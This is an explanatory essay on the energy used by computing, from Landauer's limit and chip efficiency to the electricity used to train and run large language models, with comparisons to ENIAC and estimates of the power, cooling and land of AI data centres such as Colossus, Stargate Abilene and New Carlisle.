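Physics sets a minimum for some kinds of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a certain amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can have only one value. This lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and at temperature *T* this means heat of at least

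**_kT_ ln 2**

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C), that is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, which is *kT* without the ln 2. The difference doesn't matter much to their results, because they aim to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

A 4-bit operation on the B300 uses about 27 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, but an operation erases more than one bit. The most efficient 4-bit multiplier that Ho's team considers switches about 30 transistors per multiplication. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum is about 30 times higher, and the B300 uses about 900,000 times that minimum.

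No conventional chip could get close to that. A transistor working near Landauer's minimum would flip at random from heat alone, and making it reliable takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more energy. Chips also use energy to charge their wires. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, which has hardly changed in one or two decades. Thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly, and better insulation could cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most.

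Ho and colleagues put the limit for conventional chips at about 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule after accounting for the energy used by switching, wires and leakage. This is about a quarter of what switching alone would allow. They describe this limit as roughly 200 times better than the chips of 2023. The B300 is newer, but its published 4-bit speed puts it further from the limit, by a factor of about 370. This is probably because few chips of 2023 could do 4-bit arithmetic, so the team had to convert from longer formats, and the B300 gained less from 4-bit numbers than a simple conversion would suggest.

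The table gives the number of years from 2025 until chips would reach each limit, starting from the B300's 4-bit speed.

| Doubling time | Conventional limit (370-fold) | Landauer's bound, 30 bits per operation (900,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years (MIT, NVIDIA GPUs) | 13 years | 31 years |
| 2 years (Epoch AI) | 17 years | 40 years |
| 2.6 years (computers after 2000) | 22 years | 51 years |

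The slowest rate may be the most realistic here, because the starting point already uses 4-bit numbers and the gains from shorter number formats, which raised the MIT trend, are mostly gone. If the conventional limit is off by a factor of ten, its dates would move five to nine years earlier or later.

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information. Engineers could in principle build reversible circuits, which keep enough information to run backwards and recover most of the energy used in each switching operation. These circuits must switch slowly to save energy, so a chip would need many more of them to do the same work in the same time. Ho's team leaves reversible circuits out of its estimate because they would require a substantial redesign of the hardware.

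## The energy used to train language models, 2018 to 2026

Developers have used more efficient chips mainly to do bigger calculations, and training a leading language model is among the biggest. Few companies publish how much electricity a training run used, so outsiders usually have to estimate it.

The first method counts chips and hours. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give this formula:

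**energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × PUE**

The second method applies the energy identity to a single training run by dividing its total operations by the operations the chips achieve per joule, then multiplying by PUE.

The two methods give the same result if their inputs are right. The first depends mostly on average power, which few developers measure. The second depends on how close the chips come to their rated speed.

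### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a page that covers the whole family of models, training the 405B model took 30.84 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour) on NVIDIA H100s. At the H100's rated 700 watts, the GPUs would have used about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

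The second method gives a similar answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports training compute of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and GPUs running at 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second each, about 40% of their peak speed. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, training would take 26.4 million GPU-hours and use 18.5 GWh.

Meta's reported hours are 17% higher than that. Restarts probably took some of the extra time, as did the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hardware faults, software bugs and maintenance interrupted the run more than 400 times, and GPUs caused about two-thirds of the interruptions. Meta's cluster of 16,000 GPUs stopped several times a day, compared with almost daily tube failures in ENIAC's early years.

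Both results cover only the GPUs. Each of Meta's servers holds eight GPUs, two ordinary processors, memory and fans. Switches connect the servers, and another 7,500 servers store data, including the copies of the model that let training resume after a fault. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user points out that Meta's link to its method leads to a paper about Google. The discussion also includes Meta's statement about Llama 2 that adding up GPU power leaves out network links, the rest of the server and cooling.

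### Rated power and real power

The manufacturer's rating for a whole server overestimates the power it draws during training. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, compared with 5.6 for the eight GPUs alone. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured one of these servers at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained a language model and an image classifier. It never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts, even with the GPUs almost fully busy.

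In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined those measurements with data from a cloud company, for a total of nine training jobs. The highest average power for any job was 7.8 kilowatts, or 76% of the rated power. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37%, while a formula the team fitted to the number of operations was off by about 11%.

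A server that draws less power can use more energy if it takes longer to finish. The Brookhaven server trained the same image classifier twice. When it processed 512 images at a time, it drew 4.6 kilowatts for 26.8 hours and used 123 kWh. When it processed 4,096 at a time, it drew 5.8 kilowatts for just over five hours and used 30 kWh. The first run was slower because the small batches left the GPUs idle until more data arrived.

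The table applies these results to Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a PUE of 1.1.

| What the estimate counts | Power per eight GPUs (kW) | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 5.6 | 21.6 |
| Whole servers at measured power | 7.8 | 30 |
| Whole servers at measured power, with PUE | 8.6 | 33 |
| Whole servers at rated power, with PUE | 11.2 | 43 |

The third row is probably the best estimate, though Meta's servers are not identical to the ones in the study. The estimate also leaves out the 7,500 storage servers, which would add about 6 GWh if each drew 400 watts, which is a guess, and all of them worked only on this run. Epoch AI's estimate that GPUs account for 40% of an AI data centre's power would put the total at 54 GWh, but that share probably describes a building running at its full rated capacity.

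### The "five cars" figure

Public interest in training energy began largely with *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, a 2019 paper by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts. They ran several language models for up to a day each and sampled the processors' power draw. They multiplied this by the training times that the models' developers had published and by a PUE of 1.58. By this estimate, training Google's 2018 model BERT on 64 GPUs used about 1,500 kWh, which ENIAC used in less than nine hours.

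A far larger figure became famous, 656,000 kWh, with emissions of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times what an average car emits over its life. It was for a neural architecture search by Google, in which a program tried thousands of versions of a translation model to find a better design. Later papers and news stories repeated it as the figure for training a single AI model. This was an easy mistake to make because the original table listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". Training the ordinary version of the model, without a search, took 201 kWh.

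Even for the search, the figure was much too high. Patterson's team, most of whom worked at Google, could look up what the company had actually run, and found that the search had used 7,500 kWh, about one 88th of the estimate. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, traces the error to two assumptions:

- Strubell's team assumed GPUs in an average data centre, but Google had used its own TPU chips in a more efficient one. This raised the estimate about fivefold.
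- They assumed that the search trained full-size models. It had actually tested small, cheap versions and enlarged only the best, which made the estimate another 18.7 times too high.

Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the second mistake was hard to avoid, because Google's paper on the search did not make it obvious that the search used small models. Training the model that the search found took only about 30 kWh on Google's hardware, so anyone who quoted 656,000 kWh for this training overstated the energy by a factor of about 22,000.

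Patterson's team concluded that developers should measure and publish their energy use, since outsiders can't reliably reconstruct it later. Strubell had asked for something similar in 2019 and later worked on the 2025 study of H100 servers.

### GPT-3 and BLOOM

A real training run soon used more energy than the mistaken estimate. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, using 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 1.287 GWh, almost twice the disputed figure. OpenAI measured the speed and power of the chips itself and gave the results to Patterson and colleagues, which makes this one of the better-supported numbers. The run used 10,000 of NVIDIA's V100 GPUs for 14.8 days, or 355 hours. Each drew 330 watts, including its share of the server and network, and the PUE was 1.1:

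**10,000 × 0.33 kW × 355 hours × 1.1 ≈ 1,289,000 kWh**

The small difference from 1,287 MWh comes from rounding.

BLOOM, released in 2022 by an international group of researchers, has almost the same number of parameters as GPT-3 but took less energy to train, at 433 MWh. *BLOOM* (2022) compares both models with Meta's OPT, at 324 MWh, and DeepMind's larger Gopher, at 1,066 MWh. Newer chips account for part of the difference, since BLOOM and OPT ran on the generation after GPT-3's V100s. BLOOM's figure also leaves out idle equipment and the data centre's overhead, which GPT-3's includes. When the researchers added these and the manufacture of the equipment, their estimate of BLOOM's carbon emissions doubled from 25 to 50 tonnes.

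Small models can also take a lot of energy to train if developers use enough text. *OLMo* (2024) estimates that pretraining, the main stage of training, used at least 239 MWh for a pair of models with 7 billion parameters each. *LLaMA* (2023) reports about 2,638 MWh for developing Meta's first Llama models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters. Conversely, Google's GShard translation model had 619 billion parameters but took 24 MWh to train, because only 0.25% of them were active for each token.

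### Growth since 2020

In 2022 the Google researchers Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that better models, chips and data centres could cut the energy used in training by a factor of up to 100. They wrote that total emissions from training would fall if everyone in the field adopted these practices. Machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's total energy use for three years while the company's use of it grew rapidly.

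Training became more energy-efficient, but developers used the savings to train larger models on more text. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 121 times as many operations as training GPT-3 but only about 26 times as much energy (33 GWh), so operations per joule had improved nearly fivefold in four years. Most of the extra computation came from the additional text. The Llama model had 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion.

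OpenAI has not published an energy figure for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that training it emitted about 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, close to the US average, that would be a little under 40 GWh. Such estimates can be far off for a single model. The same method gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published values of 50 to 80, because it assumes the wrong location and electricity supply.

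Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had one of the largest training runs with a public energy estimate. Ostrovsky writes that the final training used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. This is roughly 50 GWh if he means electricity, at about 12,000 kWh a person, or roughly 300 GWh if he means all energy, including petrol and heating fuel.

The higher reading is more plausible. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system had 200,000 AI chips and required about 300 megawatts in March 2025. At full power, Colossus would use 50 GWh in a week and 300 GWh in six weeks, and xAI is unlikely to have trained its best model in only a week. For comparison, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Ostrovsky's round number for a recent leading model, would use about 87 GWh at the efficiency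 of the Llama run.

The power used by the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. It grew despite more efficient chips because computing speed rose faster than efficiency. Pilz's team studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that from 2019 to 2025 the speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their computing per watt grew 1.34-fold. These rates imply that power grew 1.87-fold a year, doubling in just over 13 months. About half of the growth in speed came from faster chips and half from using more of them.

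The energy used in a training run has grown faster than the power it draws, because runs have also become longer. GPT-3's chips and their cooling drew about 3.6 megawatts for two weeks. Colossus required 83 times as much power, and if Grok 4 took 300 GWh to train, it used about 230 times as much energy as GPT-3. Between those two runs, energy use roughly tripled each year.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading system will need 9 gigawatts in June 2030 if the trend in power continues. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, jointly project that the largest training runs will need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Growth from Colossus's 300 megawatts to 4 gigawatts by mid-2030 would require a doubling only every 17 months, so the lower projection allows for a considerable slowdown.

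### Energy used before the final run

These figures are for final training runs. Developers first try out designs and settings, and many of those attempts fail. Strubell's team counted every job it ran to develop one of its own small language models from 2018. Over six months, the team ran 4,789 jobs, which took 239,942 GPU-hours. Training the final model once took 120 GPU-hours, about 0.05% of that total.

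Very large runs are too expensive to repeat 2,000 times, so the final run makes up a larger share of the total for big models. BLOOM's final run caused about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their final runs emitted as much carbon as a year's electricity use in 65 American homes. Including development and hardware manufacturing raised this to 98 homes, so the final runs caused about two-thirds of the total emissions.

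The share seems to be even lower at companies that develop leading models. Ostrovsky reports that final runs accounted for less than 25% of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If energy use is proportional to spending, research as a whole would use more than four times the energy of the final runs, or more than 1.2 TWh for a 300 GWh run.

The small test runs that developers use to plan a big model cannot explain this gap. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by training many models with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, and a hundred runs at that limit would add less than 3% to the computation of the final run. The experiments that used the most computation are more likely to be large models that the company abandoned or never released.

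Company totals better show how much electricity training uses overall. Google used 12.2 TWh in 2019. Patterson estimates that machine learning uses 10 to 15% of the company's energy and that training uses two-fifths of that, which implies between 490 and 730 GWh for training of all kinds. Google's chatbot Meena used 0.23 GWh in its final training run, the most of the four Google language models that Patterson's team examined, but still less than 1/2,000 of the company's training energy.

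### ENIAC's lifetime energy

The usual figure for ENIAC's working life is about 80,000 hours. That is nearly every hour from December 1945 to October 1955, excluding the time the machine was dismantled for its move to Aberdeen, so it must include breakdowns and idle time between jobs. At 174 kilowatts, 80,000 hours comes to 13.9 GWh. This is probably too high, since the operators must have switched the machine off at times. At 150 kilowatts, the lowest published power figure, the total would be 12 GWh.

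The table compares the higher total with the training runs. Its figures do not all count the same uses of energy. BLOOM's figure excludes overhead and would be larger with it included.

| Training run | Year | Energy (MWh) | Compared with ENIAC's lifetime (13,900 MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 1.5 | 1/9,200 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1,287 | 1/11 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 433 | 1/32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 33,000 | 2.4 times |
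| Grok 4 | 2025 | 300,000 | 22 times |

GPT-3's training used about a tenth as much electricity as ENIAC did in all its 80,000 hours of operation. If ENIAC had done nothing but additions in that time, it would have completed about 1.4 trillion of them. GPT-3's chips did that many operations every six microseconds during training. At ENIAC's speed, the same training would have taken two trillion years.

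The comparison depends on which model is chosen. Training GPT-3 used less energy than ENIAC did over its lifetime, but training Grok 4, only five years later, used as much as 22 ENIACs would over their lifetimes. Total energy also doesn't show how much power each machine drew. ENIAC used its energy over nearly ten years, whereas xAI's Colossus data center needed as much power at one moment as 1,700 ENIACs. The local grid has to supply all of that power at once, however short the training run is.

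ENIAC's total also covers more, since it includes every test, breakdown and useful calculation in the machine's life, while the training figures leave out experiments and all later use of the model. If research brought the total to four times the energy of the final run, GPT-3 would have used about 5 GWh, still well below ENIAC. That figure excludes the energy needed to run the finished model. Patterson and colleagues cite a 2019 NVIDIA estimate that running finished models made up 80 to 90% of all machine-learning work.

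## The power, floor space and land of AI data centres

xAI's Colossus data centre needed as much power as 1,700 ENIACs in March 2025, but its main building, at 785,000 square feet, covers only about 440 times ENIAC's floor area. Computers use more power per square metre than they did in 1946. How much more depends on whether one measures the rack, the building or the whole site.

### The rack

A rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and draws about 130 kilowatts, according to the IEA. Racks in data centres that don't run AI commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. The Blackwell rack draws three-quarters as much power as ENIAC did, in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the rack's footprint at about half a square metre, so its power density is about 260 kilowatts per square metre, compared with one kilowatt per square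 metre for ENIAC. This exaggerates the difference, because only ENIAC's area included space to walk around the machine.

The IEA finds that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. Its 2020 baseline, 13 kilowatts for an NVIDIA rack with 32 chips, looks too low. At 400 watts each, the chips alone would draw 12.8 kilowatts, which leaves almost nothing for the processors, networking and storage that the IEA says are included. In NVIDIA's later Blackwell rack, the chips draw 72 of the 130 kilowatts. If the chips' share was the same in 2020, the older rack would have drawn about 23 kilowatts, and density would have risen less than sixfold since.

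The expected fourfold rise depends largely on Kyber, a 600-kilowatt rack that NVIDIA has announced for its Rubin Ultra chips. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the reported delay to problems with a large circuit board inside the rack, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA denies that Kyber is late, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026).

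NVIDIA packs its chips closely for much the same reason that Cray packed the CDC 6600. The 72 GPUs have to exchange data constantly to work as one computer, and short connections save time and energy. As with the 6600, the price is heat that air can no longer easily remove. The air a rack needs follows from a simple formula:

**air flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of air × temperature rise)**

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1,200 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air can warm by 15°C, a 130-kilowatt rack needs about 7 cubic metres a second. In 1952 engineers studying UNIVAC's overheating recommended twice that flow for about the same heat, but they could spread it over a room full of cabinets. The front of a rack is only about 1.3 square metres, so the air would have to enter the tightly packed electronics at 20 kilometres an hour. A 600-kilowatt rack would need a storm-force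 wind of 90 kilometres an hour.

Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so two litres of water a second would cool the 130-kilowatt rack. In practice, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it out of the room. Many sites then use chillers, which work like refrigerators, to move the heat from the water to the outside air. Others let some of the water evaporate in a cooling tower.

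NVIDIA's Rubin generation uses coolant at 45°C (Hale, 2026, *Nvidia’s direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win*). Outside air is nearly always cooler than that, so the heat can flow outdoors with little or no refrigeration. NVIDIA says this eliminates "massive amounts of power usage". That is plausible for sites that would otherwise run chillers all year, but a site already at a PUE of 1.1 has little left to save.

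The density of the racks determines whether a data centre needs liquid cooling, so even a very large AI data centre can do without it. Amazon cools its site at New Carlisle, Indiana, directly with air, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The site uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and has more than a gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch expects air-cooled designs to become less practical as racks become denser.

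Dense racks also need thick cables. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power. The heat lost in a cable is proportional to its resistance and to the square of the current, so at half the current a cable can have four times the resistance, and therefore a quarter of the copper, for the same loss. This is why the IEA expects new AI data centres to move from 400 to 800 volts. With the older arrangement, the power equipment for the densest racks would take up as much space as the computers.

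### The building

Power density has risen much less for whole buildings than for racks. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, has eight main buildings of 484,960 square feet (45,000 square metres) each. Dividing the site's estimated IT power equally gives about 103 megawatts per building, or 2.3 kilowatts per square metre, a little more than twice ENIAC's density. The racks have more than a hundred times ENIAC's density, but aisles, network equipment, pumps, electrical gear and other things take up most of the floor.

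A SAGE air-defence centre had 57,500 square feet for its pair of computers and their displays, about an eighth of the area of one Abilene building. An Abilene building has 103 megawatts of IT power, 137 times the 750 kilowatts that IBM gave for the SAGE computers. With cooling included, the building's power is 147 megawatts, 49 times the 3 megawatts that MITRE gave for a whole SAGE site. Power per square foot has therefore risen between 6 and 16 times. Much of the space in a SAGE centre was for the people watching the screens, whereas an AI building has little need for such space.

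By MITRE's higher figure, the 23 SAGE systems of the early 1960s together drew 69 megawatts, which is still less than half of what this building can draw.

### The land

Epoch AI measured the land area of three sites by tracing the edge of the cleared ground on satellite images. The areas include adjoining substations but exclude power plants further away. The table also lists Epoch's estimates of IT power and the resulting power densities.

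| Site | IT power (MW) | Main buildings (sq km) | Whole site (sq km) | Watts per sq m of building | Watts per sq m of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 4,700 | 870 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 0.36 | 3.5 | 2,300 | 240 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana (planned for 2028) | 1,632 | Unknown | 11.0 | Unknown | 150 |

Colossus 1 is by far the most compact because xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory. Averaged over all its land, including the substations, its power density is 84% of that inside ENIAC's room. At Abilene, the main buildings cover a tenth of the site. Hyperion is about five miles long and a mile wide, and Meta may add buildings there after 2028, which would raise the site's power density.

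Developers have little reason to save land, because it is probably a very small part of a data centre's cost. Epoch puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $31 billion for Abilene. If Abilene's 875 acres cost $50,000 each, which is a guess, the land would account for about 0.14% of that.

The total area is also modest. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centres with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. If they all used as much land per gigawatt as Abilene, they would cover about 67 square kilometres, slightly more than Manhattan. Land use matters to people who live beside a site, but it does not limit AI the way electricity might.

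### The largest sites in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and Stargate Abilene at 824. New Carlisle's computing equipment alone could draw as much power as about 6,000 ENIACs. Epoch has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, making it the largest. Meta's Prometheus, at 676, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at 636, are fourth and fifth.

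These figures are capacities, and Epoch says average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. With Epoch's usual allowance of 20% for cooling and electrical losses at Amazon sites, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 megawatts and would average between 750 and 1,000. The city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts, so the common comparison of a data centre to a city is accurate here.

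The order of the top sites is uncertain. Epoch reckons that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. It led in early November only because Epoch counted two of its buildings as running since October. Without them it would have had 910 megawatts, less than Colossus 2. Epoch had no direct evidence that the two buildings were running. It used a rule of thumb that a building starts running five months after its roof is finished, and added four months because other equipment was incomplete.

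### Estimating power from satellite images

Companies seldom publish the power of a site, but they can't easily hide one. AI data centres have large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and usually a substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify the type of cooling equipment from satellite images, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They fitted that model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate:

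**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable formula:

**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14**

The factor of 1.14 covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Another check is the air quality permit that sites need because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each.

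Colossus 2 provides a test of the first formula. In September 2025 Epoch counted 121 chillers there from satellite images, enough for about 200 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX later stated in a filing for investors that the first phase had about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch takes this to mean the power of the servers, so multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power. The estimate based on chillers was therefore about a sixth too low.

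At a Google site in Omaha, the match was even closer. Epoch's model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the water flow stated in a permit implies 211.7 megawatts. At sites where another estimate was available, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch adjusted the model to fit reference data, so it is probably less accurate at other sites than its agreement with known sites suggests.

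Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. At Abilene, six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

The cooling method does not work for New Carlisle, because the site has no large outdoor cooling units. Epoch relies there on permits, construction progress and an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running. The IEA instead infers the capacity of AI sites in the United States from their completed floor space.

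### A check on efficiency

Computing capacity at the largest data centres has grown faster than power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If both trends are right, the difference between the two growth rates should equal the gain in efficiency.

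Doubling every seven months means growth by a factor of 2<sup>12/7</sup>, or 3.28, in a year. Doubling every ten months means a factor of 2<sup>12/10</sup>, or 2.30. Computing per watt must therefore have grown by:

**3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43**

That is 43% a year, close to the 40% Rahman found for leading AI chips and between the IEA's 30 to 40% and MIT's 55%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch calculates most of its computing figures by multiplying a site's power by the efficiency of the chips it probably contains. The calculation therefore partly recovers the efficiency that Epoch assumed. The trend in computing is also based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch varied the data at random within their likely errors, 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year. If the power trend is held fixed, this range implies an efficiency gain of between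 zero and 120% a year.

SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, disclosed the number and type of chips at both its Colossus sites, which allows a less circular check. Epoch AI measures computing in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In September 2024 Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents and used 139 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Thirteen months later the first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000 and used 239 megawatts, which is 62% more computing per megawatt. The increase works out to 53% a year based on when the sites opened, or 27% a year based on when NVIDIA introduced the chips, in 2022 and 2024. The second rate is a better guide to progress in hardware, because the first also reflects how quickly xAI replaced an ageing design with a new one.

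Records don't arrive smoothly, either. Epoch expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

### Where the power goes

Only about 40% of an AI data centre's peak power reaches the GPUs. Epoch AI calculates this from NVIDIA's specifications and typical overheads. For every watt that the GPUs use, the complete servers use 1.53. Other IT equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4:

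**1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44**

| Use | Watts per GPU watt | Share of peak power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1.00 | 41% |
| Rest of the servers | 0.53 | 22% |
| Network switches and other IT equipment | 0.21 | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses and lighting | 0.70 | 29% |

The last row depends heavily on the site and the weather. The factor of 1.4 is a peak PUE, for when the whole site is working hardest. At Google's average PUE of about 1.1, the GPUs or equivalent chips would use 52% of the site's electricity if the other ratios stayed the same. Halving the chips' energy per operation would therefore not halve the site's electricity use unless the memory, network and ordinary processors improved too.

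### Are computers room-sized again?

Abilene's racks would fit side by side on one football pitch, on a site the size of 490 pitches. This assumes about 5,600 racks, the number that the site's 824 megawatts would supply at 130 kilowatts per rack, with Epoch's allowance for other IT equipment.

The racks in an AI data centre can work as one computer, depending on what they are doing. During a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. The IEA reports that the power draw of AI data centres has swung by tens of megawatts, around half of their rated capacity, in less than a second. The power draw of independent computers would not rise and fall together like this, so in that respect the site behaves as a single machine.

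At other times operators divide the same racks among different jobs and customers, so that they work as many separate computers. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. Developers have also linked several campuses to work as one computer for training, although not yet for the largest runs.

"Room-sized" is a fair description of one hall of racks, but a large training run needs more space and much of the everyday work needs less. A single rack is closer to ENIAC as a machine because it draws a similar amount of power and its chips work together as one computer, though it takes up less than a hundredth of the floor space. Abilene fills eight very large buildings because OpenAI wanted thousands of racks, each of which can run many language models by itself.

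## The energy used to answer a prompt or run an agent

A rack of AI chips normally answers many people's prompts at once, because answering them one at a time would waste most of the electricity. The energy each answer takes depends on the size of the model, the length of the prompt and the answer, and how many other prompts the chips are handling.

### How a model reads and writes

The chips running a model first process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, in a single pass called prefill. They save the intermediate results, known as the key-value (KV) cache, for reuse. The model then generates its answer in a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to run the model again for every token.

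Generating each token requires fetching the model's parameters from memory, which can take far more energy than the arithmetic. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each stored as an 8-bit number. Fetching them moves 800 billion bits, which takes 4 joules at the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho's team estimates for a separate memory chip. The 200 billion operations that follow take about 0.05 joules at the B300's rated efficiency.

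Batching avoids most of this energy use. If the chips generate the next token of 64 answers together, they can fetch the parameters once for all 64, which reduces the energy for fetching them to 0.06 joules per token. The saving is smaller in practice because the chips must also fetch each user's KV cache, and the caches eventually fill the memory, which limits the batch size. Many recent models also use different parameters for different tokens, so fewer answers share each fetch.

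*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, found that batching made the whole system 3.2 times as efficient when the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) measured reading the prompt and writing the answer separately on an H100. It used a run with a one-token answer to measure reading, since such a run is nearly all reading, and subtracted the result from a full run to measure writing. It found that with small batches, memory limited the speed of writing regardless of model size.

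The energy used to write an answer grows roughly in proportion to its length. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports about 1.72 joules per written token in its tests, so a 500-token answer would take about 860 joules, or 0.24 watt-hours. The study concludes that reading the prompt adds a negligible amount, but this can't be true of very long prompts. Our World in Data quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query, 2.5 for one with 7,500 words of input and 40 for one with 75,000 words. The longest prompt has ten times as many words as the middle one but takes sixteen times the energy, because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it.

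### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

The best-known early figure, 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, comes from a 2023 article by the researcher Alex de Vries. He used an outside estimate that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, each with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Running all day at their rated 6.5 kilowatts each, these servers would use 564 megawatt-hours. Dividing that by an assumed 195 million queries a day gives 2.9 watt-hours per query. Elsworth and colleagues list other assumptions behind the estimate, including a model with 175 billion parameters and typical lengths for prompts and answers. Journalists often described the result as ten times the energy of a Google search, because Google had put a search at 0.3 watt-hours in 2009.

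In early 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI redid the estimate for a newer model, GPT-4o, running on H100s, and got about 0.3 watt-hours per prompt. He assumed that GPT-4o used about 100 billion parameters per token.

A calculation with round numbers gives the same result. An answer of 500 tokens takes 100 trillion operations. An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so this estimate assumes it runs at a tenth of that speed. The answer then occupies one GPU for about a second. If the GPU and its share of the server and cooling draw 1,050 watts, the answer takes 1,050 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours. The assumed speed is the weakest part of the estimate, and at a twentieth of the peak speed and the same power, the answer would take twice as much energy.

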